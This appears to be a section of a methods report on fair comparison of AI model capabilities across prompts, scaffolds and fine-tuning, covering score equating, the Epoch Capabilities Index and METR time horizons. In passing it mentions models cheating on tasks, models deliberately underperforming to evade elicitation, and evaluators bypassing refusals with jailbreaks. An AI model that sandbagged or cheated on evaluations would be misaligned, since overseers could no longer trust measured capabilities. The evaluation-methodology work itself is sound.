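To help decide, the evaluator could prompt B to write its own checklist before starting, without supplying its contents. If B still scores close to 78, it already had the knowledge and only needed a prompt to use it. If it falls back to about 50, its score with the plain prompt, the knowledge probably came from the evaluator's checklist. For a danger assessment, the distinction matters less if the checklist is easy to find, because an attacker could supply it too.

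Unlike schools, which must decide in advance who qualifies for help, evaluators can run every model with and without the checklist, so they don't need to work out which models need it.

### Equal effort and equal training

Since nobody can be certain of having found the best setting, an evaluator might instead commit to searching equally hard for each model. Other people can check this if the evaluator measures effort in definite units, such as engineers' hours, prompts tried or money spent. The results also show how well each model would do for a team with those resources.

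Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal elicitation gaps, the distances between models' measured scores and their best scores. Suppose two models start with gaps of 20 points. The engineers know the first model's family well and halve its gap every five hours, while the second model's gap takes 20 hours to halve. After ten hours on each, the gaps are 5 and about 14 points. If the models are equally capable, the second would still score about nine points lower because its best performance is harder to elicit.

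Another approach is to fine-tune every model on the same relevant data before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose. They argue that one model family may seem better than another only because its training included more material resembling the test. After they fine-tuned the models this way, many abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in certain models no longer seemed to.

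*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) is the largest study of this approach. The researchers fine-tuned 61 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They gave every model the same training examples, up to 50,000 per benchmark, tried the same three learning rates, and chose the one that did best on separate validation questions. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%.

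Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning reveals a model's potential, while a direct test measures its performance as released. They found that how well an untuned base model predicts ordinary text was a good guide to its rank after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so at least part of the common ranking existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still have raised the agreement by erasing some real specialisations and making the models more alike.

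The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed to the reported agreement. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in more than 20% of the models. The agreement therefore applies to benchmarks where fine-tuning works well. On a medical exam, thousands of practice questions can teach both medicine and the exam format, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models already had the knowledge.

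In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Giving every model the same training data doesn't make the comparison fair if some sources suit some models better.

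Their alternative needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They then give it the benchmark's questions without the solutions and reward whichever answer it gives most often. Results on MATH500 varied by less than one point across three starting examples. That spread isn't quite comparable with the 16-point range, because the three examples came from the same benchmark while the four training sets came from different places.

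Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models this way, the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

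That is plausible, but rewarding the most common answer also makes a model more consistent. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and spreads its errors over many answers, this reward pushes it towards being right every time. The base model may therefore have gained something besides familiarity. Also, the 27-point figure comes from scores in earlier papers, so differences in test conditions may account for some of the change.

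Equal training could also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats competition between developers as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. With equal fine-tuning before the test, and under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. Developers would then gain less from preparing a model for a particular test.

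For dangerous capabilities, equal training is most relevant to models with public weights, because attackers can fine-tune them. Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune commercial models, and a training set for a hacking or bioweapons test could itself be dangerous. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model, but they accept that if very little training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the amount of computing needed.

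### Varying conditions that nobody can equalise

Animal psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In *Phyletic Differences in Learning* (1965), M. E. Bitterman discussed experiments in which an animal got food for choosing one of two options, and the experimenter repeatedly switched which option gave food. Rats adapted faster with each switch, but fish didn't. The fish might have been worse at this kind of learning, or just less hungry.

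Evaluators can't make one prompt equally suitable for two models, but they can vary prompts, scaffolds and budgets widely and check whether the difference between the models persists. Bitterman proposed a similar approach for comparing fish with rats. Nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, since a day without food affects them differently, but experimenters can vary the fish's hunger widely. If the fish don't improve at any level of hunger, hunger can't explain the difference between fish and rats.

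Suppose a fourth invented model, D, scores 40 with the plain prompt, 45 with the worked example and 50 with the checklist. A, B and C all beat it in every setting, so they also beat it on best score and on any weighted average. They beat it on an equal-effort score too if the evaluator tries the same settings for each model. None of A, B and C beats another in every setting, so their order depends on the target quantity.

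The method can only rule out explanations that the researcher tests. Later experiments, some from Bitterman's own laboratory, found that goldfish did improve under different training conditions. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that some untested condition could nearly always explain an animal's failure. Similarly, a new scaffold might let D catch up, and testing three prompts does little to rule that out. Testing more widely also takes many runs, since four prompts, three scaffolds and three budgets already make 36 settings.

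An evaluator can still report that A, B and C beat D in every setting tried without choosing a target quantity. To rank A, B and C, the evaluator has to know what the ranking is for. A company that can't change its plain prompt should choose C. If the evaluator wants to know which model would be most useful to an attacker who can write or find the checklist, B should rank first, even though it comes last of the three with the plain prompt.

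## Can scores from different prompts and scaffolds be put on one scale?

An evaluator who knows what a ranking is for may still lack the scores to produce it. One developer might have tested its model in its own scaffold and another in a plain loop, while an older model can no longer be run. The evaluator would then like to convert a model's score in one elicitation setting into the score it would have got in another, as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

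Testing organisations routinely convert scores because an admissions test has many versions, called forms, and some are harder than others. Linking is any conversion of scores from one test to the scale of another. Equating is a strict kind of linking, after which a score of 600 means the same thing whichever form the candidate took.

### What equating requires

The psychometricians Paul Holland and Neil Dorans set out five requirements in 2006. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how two elicitation settings could fail to meet them.

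| Requirement | Meaning | How two settings could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same trait | One scaffold supplies a plan, so only the other tests planning |
| Equal reliability | Luck affects both scores equally | One setting averages six attempts and the other uses one |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and then converting it back returns the original | The evaluator converts with a regression line |
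| Equity | A test taker has no reason to prefer either test | A developer prefers the scaffold that suits its model |
| Population invariance | The same conversion works in every group | One scaffold helps some model families more than others |

Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity, the idea that test takers should be indifferent to which test they take, a tenet rather than a requirement. Frederic Lord showed in 1980 that equity is hard to achieve because, at each level of ability, a test taker must have the same chance of getting each score on both tests, not just the same average. This happens only if neither test has measurement error, or if the tests are already so alike that nobody needs to convert the scores. Testing organisations therefore accept approximate equating and check how far off it is.

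The measurement specialist Brennan discusses a longer list of requirements, one of which is that the measurement conditions be the same. Using two scaffolds violates that requirement by definition, but so does giving an exam on paper and on a computer, and scores from those two versions sometimes differ very little. A change of conditions is therefore a reason to check a conversion, but it doesn't prove that the conversion will fail.

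Population invariance is the easiest requirement to check with data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced measures of how much the conversion varies between groups. The analyst fits one conversion to everybody, e(x), and a separate one to each group j, eⱼ(x). At a score of x, the disagreement is

RMSD(x) = √(Σ wⱼ[eⱼ(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y,

where wⱼ is the group's share of the test takers and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on the test whose scale the analyst is converting to. A value of zero means that the conversion is the same in every group.

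*Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* points out that a conversion usually depends somewhat on the group, so analysts have to decide how much is too much. For AI models, a sensible limit depends on the size of the lead the evaluator wants to interpret. A conversion that is off by two points can support a claim about a 20-point lead but not about a one-point lead.

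### How to fit a conversion

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the standard ways to collect the data. In a single-group design, every test taker takes both tests. In a random-groups design, the analyst randomly splits the test takers in half and gives each half a different test. In an anchor-test design, two groups that may differ in ability take different tests, but both also answer a common set of items.

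The single-group design suits AI models best. Suppose an evaluator has 30 models whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a random 15 run in one scaffold and the rest in the other, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5.5 points (15 × √(2/15)) just because the two groups may differ in ability. Running all 30 models in both scaffolds removes that error.

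The simplest conversion with a single group is linear equating, which matches the averages and the spreads:

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X).

Suppose a group of models averages 50% in setting X, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 62% in setting Y, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scores 60% in X is one standard deviation above average, so its converted score is 62 + 0.8 × 10 = 70%. Converting 70% back gives 50 + 1.25 × 8 = 60%, as symmetry requires.

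A regression line would not put the two settings on a common scale, because converting a score to the other setting and back changes it. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts 68.4% in Y for the model with 60% in X, but predicting back from 68.4% gives 56.4%. This happens because it treats an unusually good score as partly luck. Regression is still better for predicting how one model will do.

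With an anchor-test design, analysts often use item response theory. They fit the model separately to each group, so each fit has its own zero and its own unit of ability. The mean–sigma method connects the two through the difficulties b of the common items:

A = σ(b_Y) / σ(b_X), B = μ(b_Y) − A × μ(b_X), θ_Y = Aθ_X + B.

For example, three common items might have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first fit and −0.5, 1 and 2.5 in the second. The spread is 1.5 times as large in the second fit, so A = 1.5. The averages are 0 and 1, so B = 1. An ability of 0.4 on the first scale becomes 1.6 on the second.

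This method goes wrong if the two groups used different scaffolds. Imagine two equally able groups of models, one in a simple loop and one in a planning scaffold that makes every task one unit easier. In the second group's fit, the common tasks look one unit easier relative to the group's average ability. The mean–sigma method assumes that the tasks haven't changed, so it estimates the second group's ability as one unit higher than the first's. Common tasks can link two scaffolds only if they are equally difficult under both.

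The evaluator can instead link the two scales by running some models in both settings, fitting a conversion to their scores, and checking it on models from other families that also ran in both. Converting the score of a model that ran in just one setting is reasonable only after that check.

### A conversion tested on GAIA

Starace's experiment with GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, used a single-group design, in which all five models ran in all three scaffolds. We can therefore treat some scores as missing, estimate them by converting the others, and compare the estimates with the actual scores.

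Suppose only the three Claude models had run in both ReAct and planner–actor–rater. On the harder questions, excluding runs that the interface fault ended, they gained 27.9 points (Opus), 22.1 (Sonnet) and 19.3 (Haiku), an average of 23.1. The table applies this average gain to all five models. It also shows a linear equating fitted to all five, y = 72.4 + 0.73(x − 57.1).

| | ReAct | Real score in planner–actor–rater | ReAct plus 23.1 | Error | Linear equating | Error |
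|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 54.5 | +3.8 | 53.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 75.4 | +1.0 | 68.9 | −5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 78.9 | −4.8 | 71.5 | −12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 92.5 | +17.3 | 81.4 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 99.5 | +21.6 | 86.5 | +8.6 |

The Claude conversion is fairly accurate for the Claude models, but it overestimates Gemini's score by 17 points and GPT-5.5's by more than 21. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.6 points when the scaffold changed, compared with the 23.1 predicted by the conversion. An evaluator who had never run GPT-5.5 in the second scaffold and relied on this conversion would have reported that it could solve nearly every task.

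Fitting the line to all five models spreads the errors across the models but doesn't remove them. The line predicts a score 12 points too low for Opus and nearly 9 points too high for GPT-5.5. It also puts GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus, although Opus scored higher in planner–actor–rater. No conversion that gives higher scores to models with higher ReAct scores can correct this reversal, because it must keep the models in their ReAct order.

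Dorans and Holland's measure quantifies how much the conversions disagree. If each conversion adds its group's average gain, the Claude conversion adds 23.1 points, the one for the other two models adds 3.7, and the one for all five adds 15.3. The root-mean-square disagreement is 9.5 points, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is larger than several of the leads between these models.

The strength of this result depends on how the faulty runs are scored. If they count as failures, the Claude models gained only 14.0, 9.7 and 11.2 points. The Claude conversion then overrates GPT-5.5 by about 10 points, the disagreement between the groups falls to 3.9 points, and no models change rank. A linear equating fitted to those scores is within about five points for every model. With the faulty runs scored this way, Starace's regression, which pools the easier and harder questions, also shows no significant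 difference in how much planner–actor–rater helped the five models.

Comparing the two planning scaffolds gives a clearer answer because they had identical tools. Even with the faulty runs counted as failures, moving from planner–actor–rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Both changes are statistically significant. A conversion that applied Haiku's loss to Gemini would underrate Gemini by 31 points.

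We can't tell from these data whether a model's family determines how much it gains from planner–actor–rater. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also had the two highest ReAct scores, so perhaps strong performers gain less, whoever built them. Testing a weaker model from Google or OpenAI would help separate the two explanations. If ability is the cause, one conversion curve might work for every family, but if family is the cause, each would need its own.

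### What remains when equating fails

The problem is general. Write a model's score in the second setting as

Y = X + s + i,

where X is its score in the first setting, s is the average gain, and i is how much more or less this model gains than average. A conversion sees only X. Two models that both scored 60% get the same converted score, even if one has i = +12 and the other has i = −12. A large model-by-setting interaction therefore breaks population invariance when it follows model families, and it breaks equity in any case, because each developer has a reason to prefer one of the settings.

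Converting scores between scaffolds can work even less well for alignment tests. In Gringras's sycophancy test, the map-reduce scaffold moved the scores of Opus and Llama 4 substantially in opposite directions but barely changed the average. A conversion based on that average would have left both scores almost unchanged.

Holland divides linking into three kinds: predicting, scale aligning and equating. Predicting is the least demanding. An evaluator can use a model's score in ReAct to predict its score in another scaffold, provided the prediction comes with an accurate margin of error. With Starace's five models, that margin is very wide. A regression on the scores in the table gives a 95% range for a sixth model that extends at least 33 points in either direction.

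Scale aligning puts scores from different tests on comparable scales but doesn't make them interchangeable. One type is a concordance, such as a table that matches scores on two college admissions tests. Universities find these tables useful, but an applicant might still do better on one test than the other. An evaluator could publish a concordance between two scaffolds for a single model family, along with the concordance's errors on models that weren't used to fit it.

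Models can keep the same order across scaffolds even when their scores change. Across Starace's five models, switching from ReAct to planner–actor–rater raised scores by 1.6 to 27.9 points. If other models' gains stay in that range, a model that leads by more than 26.3 points in ReAct will still lead in planner–actor–rater. GPT-5.5's 45-point lead over Haiku is large enough, but its 21-point lead over Opus isn't. The range comes from only five models, though, and a new model could easily fall outside it.

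### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI already combines scores from many different settings. With Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method connects benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It fits the equation

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

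where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter item response model with whole benchmarks in place of items. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model.

The equation has no term for the elicitation setting. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, scaffold and amount of computing, and that scores collected from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. To see where those differences go, suppose that elicitation changes a model's effective capability on a benchmark by

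e_m + f_b + r_mb.

Here e_m is how well evaluators elicited model m across all benchmarks, f_b is an effect shared by every model tested on benchmark b, and r_mb is the remainder. The fit adds e_m to its estimate of the model's capability and subtracts f_b from its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty, so only r_mb can appear as a gap between predicted and actual scores.

Ho and colleagues found such gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google more for images. But a programming scaffold that suits Claude would also produce the SWE-bench gap, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the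 scores alone.

Uneven elicitation of one model can also distort the score of another. Suppose evaluators ran model B on an old benchmark with a plain prompt and on a new benchmark with a scaffold that raised its effective capability by two units. If B is the only link between the benchmarks, the fit will underestimate the new benchmark's difficulty by two units. If model C was run only on the new benchmark, without a special scaffold, its estimated capability will then be two units too low. With many linking models, such errors partly cancel, unless evaluators tend to use better scaffolds on newer benchmarks.

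The current, larger index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported scores for the other 14. Those 14 include Cybench, a test of hacking skill, so the part of the index closest to dangerous capabilities depends partly on how well each developer elicited its own model.

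If a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This makes the index closer to a comparison of best scores than of scores at a common setting, but it favours models that people have tested in more ways. If a model's scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, on average the highest of five will be about 3.5 points above the model's mean, while a single score will equal the mean.

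The effect of a better setting on the index depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If a better scaffold raised a score from about 50% to 60%, the gain would look like five index points of extra capability on WeirdML but two on ARC-AGI. The fit then averages these effects over all the model's benchmarks.

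The scale's units are defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If better elicitation had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by two points, the two models would be only 18 points apart on the current scale. Stretching those 18 points back to 20 would widen the gap between any other two models by about 11%, even though those models had been tested in the same way as before.

In 2026, the index moved to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new model treats each score as its expected value plus random noise, and the amount of noise can differ between benchmarks. This describes the effect of occasional bad prompts, but not of a scaffold that suits one model family on every agent benchmark, because that scaffold shifts scores in the same direction each time.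 The published intervals can therefore be too narrow for comparing models from different families.

There are doubts about the common scale even apart from elicitation. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single score can't reproduce both patterns, so the post uses four. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its steps, so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

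The best evidence for the index is that it predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. METR chooses its scaffold for each model, so uneven elicitation evidently hasn't prevented the index from tracking broad differences in capability. It could still change the order of models with similar scores. The ten most capable models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress at the best models' rate of 0.55 units a year. The current index also includes METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks, so further agreement with METR is less informative.

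Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper, lists among the next steps an evaluation infrastructure that would allow like-for-like comparisons of scores. For now, the index is a form of scale aligning. It can show that this year's models are far ahead of those from two years ago, but a lead of a point or two between current models may reflect who tested them and how.

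### METR's change of tasks and software

METR expresses its time horizons in human working time, so a horizon of two hours should mean the same thing on any set of tasks. This is true only if two-hour tasks in different sets are about equally hard for AI.

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and replaced Vivaria, METR's own evaluation software, with AISI's Inspect. METR reran 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to their scaffold.

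The change from old to new horizons varied by model. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. METR's comparison table gives old and new horizons for seven models. Linear equating on the logarithms of these horizons gives a slope of about 1.27, so each doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.27 doublings on the new ones. METR's estimated doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell by nearly the same factor, 1.26, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

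Even with that stretch, the conversion is poor for individual models. It would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7.4 hours on the new tasks, while METR estimates 5.3, and GPT-5 about 2.9 hours, while METR estimates 3.6. Much of the difference could be noise, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve.

METR also separately tested the change of software, which is closer to a change of elicitation setting. The table shows five models' horizons on the old tasks.

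| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times as long in Inspect. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR considers this reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. However, when METR ran GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both systems on the new tasks, it found almost no change. o3's horizons were 116 and 119 minutes.

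METR's check is the kind of test a conversion needs, and it supports treating the two systems as roughly interchangeable on the new tasks. But it covered only three models from two developers, so it can't establish this for every model family. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR also had to combine new results with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This assumes that these older models' horizons would have stayed the same on the new tasks, although the horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell. If the older models' horizons would have fallen too, the real trend is steeper than the combined one.

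The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to analyse 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in elicitation could multiply a weak model's horizon several times but barely lengthen a stronger model's.

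Errors that affect every model alike distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This result doesn't extend to elicitation, which may have improved more for newer models than for older ones.

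METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. In May 2026, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its 228 tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR estimates that horizons on the 228 tasks have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a scaffold that lengthened a model's horizon by half would look like less than two months of progress, compared with four months when horizons doubled every seven months.

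Linking each new set of tasks to the old one requires results from models that are neither too weak for the new tasks nor too strong for the old ones. A model that passes 99% of the old tasks is little help in comparing the two sets. METR's November update also describes a modelling method for a measure called MCI. Any such method can combine results from many tasks, but it can separate a model's ability from its elicitation only if at least some models were run in more than one setting and their gains from changing settings were similar enough to apply to the other models.

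## How should evaluators carry out and report elicitation for each model?

No statistical method can make up for runs that nobody did, so an evaluator has to plan a comparison before testing starts. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the decision that the scores will inform, and choose the target quantity that fits it.
2. List the permitted settings, including prompts, scaffolds, tools, token budgets and whether safeguards are on.
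3. Give every model the same budget for searching those settings, in units that somebody else can check.
4. Do all the searching on tuning items.
5. Read the failed runs and repair faults that have nothing to do with ability.
6. Freeze the chosen settings, then run the final test on items that played no part in the search.
7. Publish the score of every model in every setting, including the settings that lost.

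Evaluators should choose the target quantity before they see the scores, because otherwise they could choose the one that gives the ranking they want. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they set up the model.

The permitted settings should match what the model's users or attackers could do. A company that can't change its prompt has only one setting. For misuse, AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in computing power. The settings for a lone amateur might include published scaffolds and well-known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) but not fine-tuning, while those for a state would include nearly everything.

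Suppose the search budget is 20 settings per model. The evaluator could use the same 12 for every model and choose the other eight to suit each one, including any its developer recommends. The shared 12 let the evaluator compare models under the same settings, and the other eight give an unusual model a chance to do well.

AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for this kind of experiment. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They look for egregious failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They then report the results in a standard format, including techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Trying every technique is a sensible way to find one model's limits but a poor way to compare models, because researchers stop when they run out of ideas, and they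 will have more ideas for a model they know well.

### Why tuning and testing need different items

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 items, and the model's true score is 50% with every prompt. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100)). The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the top-scoring prompt looks about 7.7 points better than it is.

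All ten prompts usually run on the same 100 items, so their errors are correlated. An unusually easy sample raises every prompt's score, which doesn't make any one prompt stand out. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation shrinks to 7.7 × √(1 − ρ). The table gives the inflation in percentage points for different numbers of prompts.

| Prompts tried | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
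|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 8.0 |

An evaluator who tries 50 prompts on one model and five on another gives the first a lead of 5.4 points by chance, or about 4 if errors are correlated. Trying the same number of prompts on both doesn't fully remove the bias, because chance affects scores less near the top of the scale. For a model that scores 90%, the best of ten prompts gains only about 4.5 points by chance, so a model at 50% appears about three points closer to it than it is.

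Searches for bad behaviour have the same flaw. If a model deceives users in 5% of conversations whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tests ten prompts in 100 conversations each, the worst prompt will appear to cause deception in nearly 9% of them.

Running the chosen prompt on fresh items removes the inflation, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. NAAIMES calls tuning on the items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its July 2026 guidance recommends dividing the items three ways:

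- an exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for choosing between prompts and other settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the final result only.

No item should appear in more than one set, and evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while they are tuning.

These proportions leave little for the final test. With 100 items, an evaluation set of 25 gives each score a standard error of 10 points and the difference between two models a standard error of about 14. The split would remove a bias of about eight points but leave random error larger than that bias. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. With 1,000 items, an evaluator could tune on 200 and test on 800, which brings the standard error of each score below two points.

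On a small test, the evaluator could instead split the items into halves, tune a prompt on each half and test it on the other. Every item then counts towards the final score, and none is tested with a prompt it helped to tune. This works best when software searches for the prompts, since engineers tuning on the second half would still remember what they learned from the first.

Information can also leak between tuning and evaluation sets that share no items. If 40 hacking tasks all involve variants of one web-server fault, an evaluator who tunes on 30 of them may write a prompt that mentions the fault, and the model will then do better on the other ten than it would on new tasks. Variants of a task should therefore go in the same set. An evaluation set also loses its value if the evaluator changes the prompt after a disappointing result and runs the set again.

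### Reading the failures

Evaluators should read transcripts of failed and anomalous runs, sort the failures by type, and track how often each type occurs. NAAIMES suggests using AI models to scan large numbers of transcripts, as long as people check a representative sample.

Reading one model's failures more carefully than another's can create a false lead. Suppose the grading software wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, and two models each solve 60% of the items. Both score 57%. If the evaluator reads all of model A's failures and corrects the grading errors, but reads none of model B's, A's score rises to 60% while B's stays at 57%.

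Reading only failed runs also pushes scores upwards, since it can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in late 2025, its reviewers found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Dropping them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it investigated only failed runs. But dropping the same tasks for GPT-5 also raised its horizon by 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

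METR also looked for false successes, and counted a run as a failure if the model had clearly cheated. If it had counted those runs as successes, the horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes.

A model may fail because the company serving it is running it in a degraded state. NAAIMES advises checking for this by comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores, but that set's five items are too few to detect anything but a total breakdown. A model whose pass rate has dropped from 80% to 60% will still pass at least three of the five about two-thirds of the time. The tuning set is better for this check.

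### What equal budgets cannot equalise

Two models given the same search budget can still be unequally elicited, for instance because the engineers know one of them better. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends working closely with the teams that trained the model after pretraining. A company can do that for its own model but rarely for a competitor's. An independent evaluator could reduce the imbalance by letting every developer submit a few settings for its own model and counting them towards that model's search budget.

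Outside evaluators also depend on what developers choose to tell them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. METR did not verify this and lists it among the assumptions behind its conclusions. If another developer gives less help, an evaluator who spends the same number of hours on its model will probably elicit less of the model's capability.

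The same token budget can allow one model fewer actions than another. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no option to generate several candidate responses at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt and warned against comparing token use directly between models. Evaluators can instead check whether each model's score has stopped rising as the budget increases. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

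How often a model refuses tasks also depends on which version the evaluator can access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is good practice for developers to keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, because even attackers with few resources can get past safety training through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. Outsiders may have only the public version. Suppose two models can each do 70% of a set of hacking tasks, but the public version of one refuses a fifth of the tasks regardless of difficulty. If an evaluator compares that version with a low-refusal version of the other model, the scores will be 56% and 70%, and the 14-point gap will come entirely from refusals. NAAIMES says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. It asks evaluators to report whether safeguards were on, how they tried to bypass them, and what effect that had.

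No search budget will reveal an ability if the model deliberately underperforms in every setting that the evaluator tries.

### When elicitation can bound risk

Elicitation can establish an upper bound on what attackers are likely to achieve with a model if the evaluator's team is at least as capable as those attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. The contractors couldn't match the whole open-source community, but they don't need to, because they can read the methods it publishes, just as the terrorists can.

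As those methods improve, the evaluator has to repeat the test. Retesting protects people only if the developer still controls the model and can respond to a bad result, which isn't the case once the weights are public. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a buffer for better techniques or giving each assessment an expiry date. Redwood Research treats separately the risk that a model becomes harmful in deployment without anyone trying to make it so, and considers that risk harder to bound.

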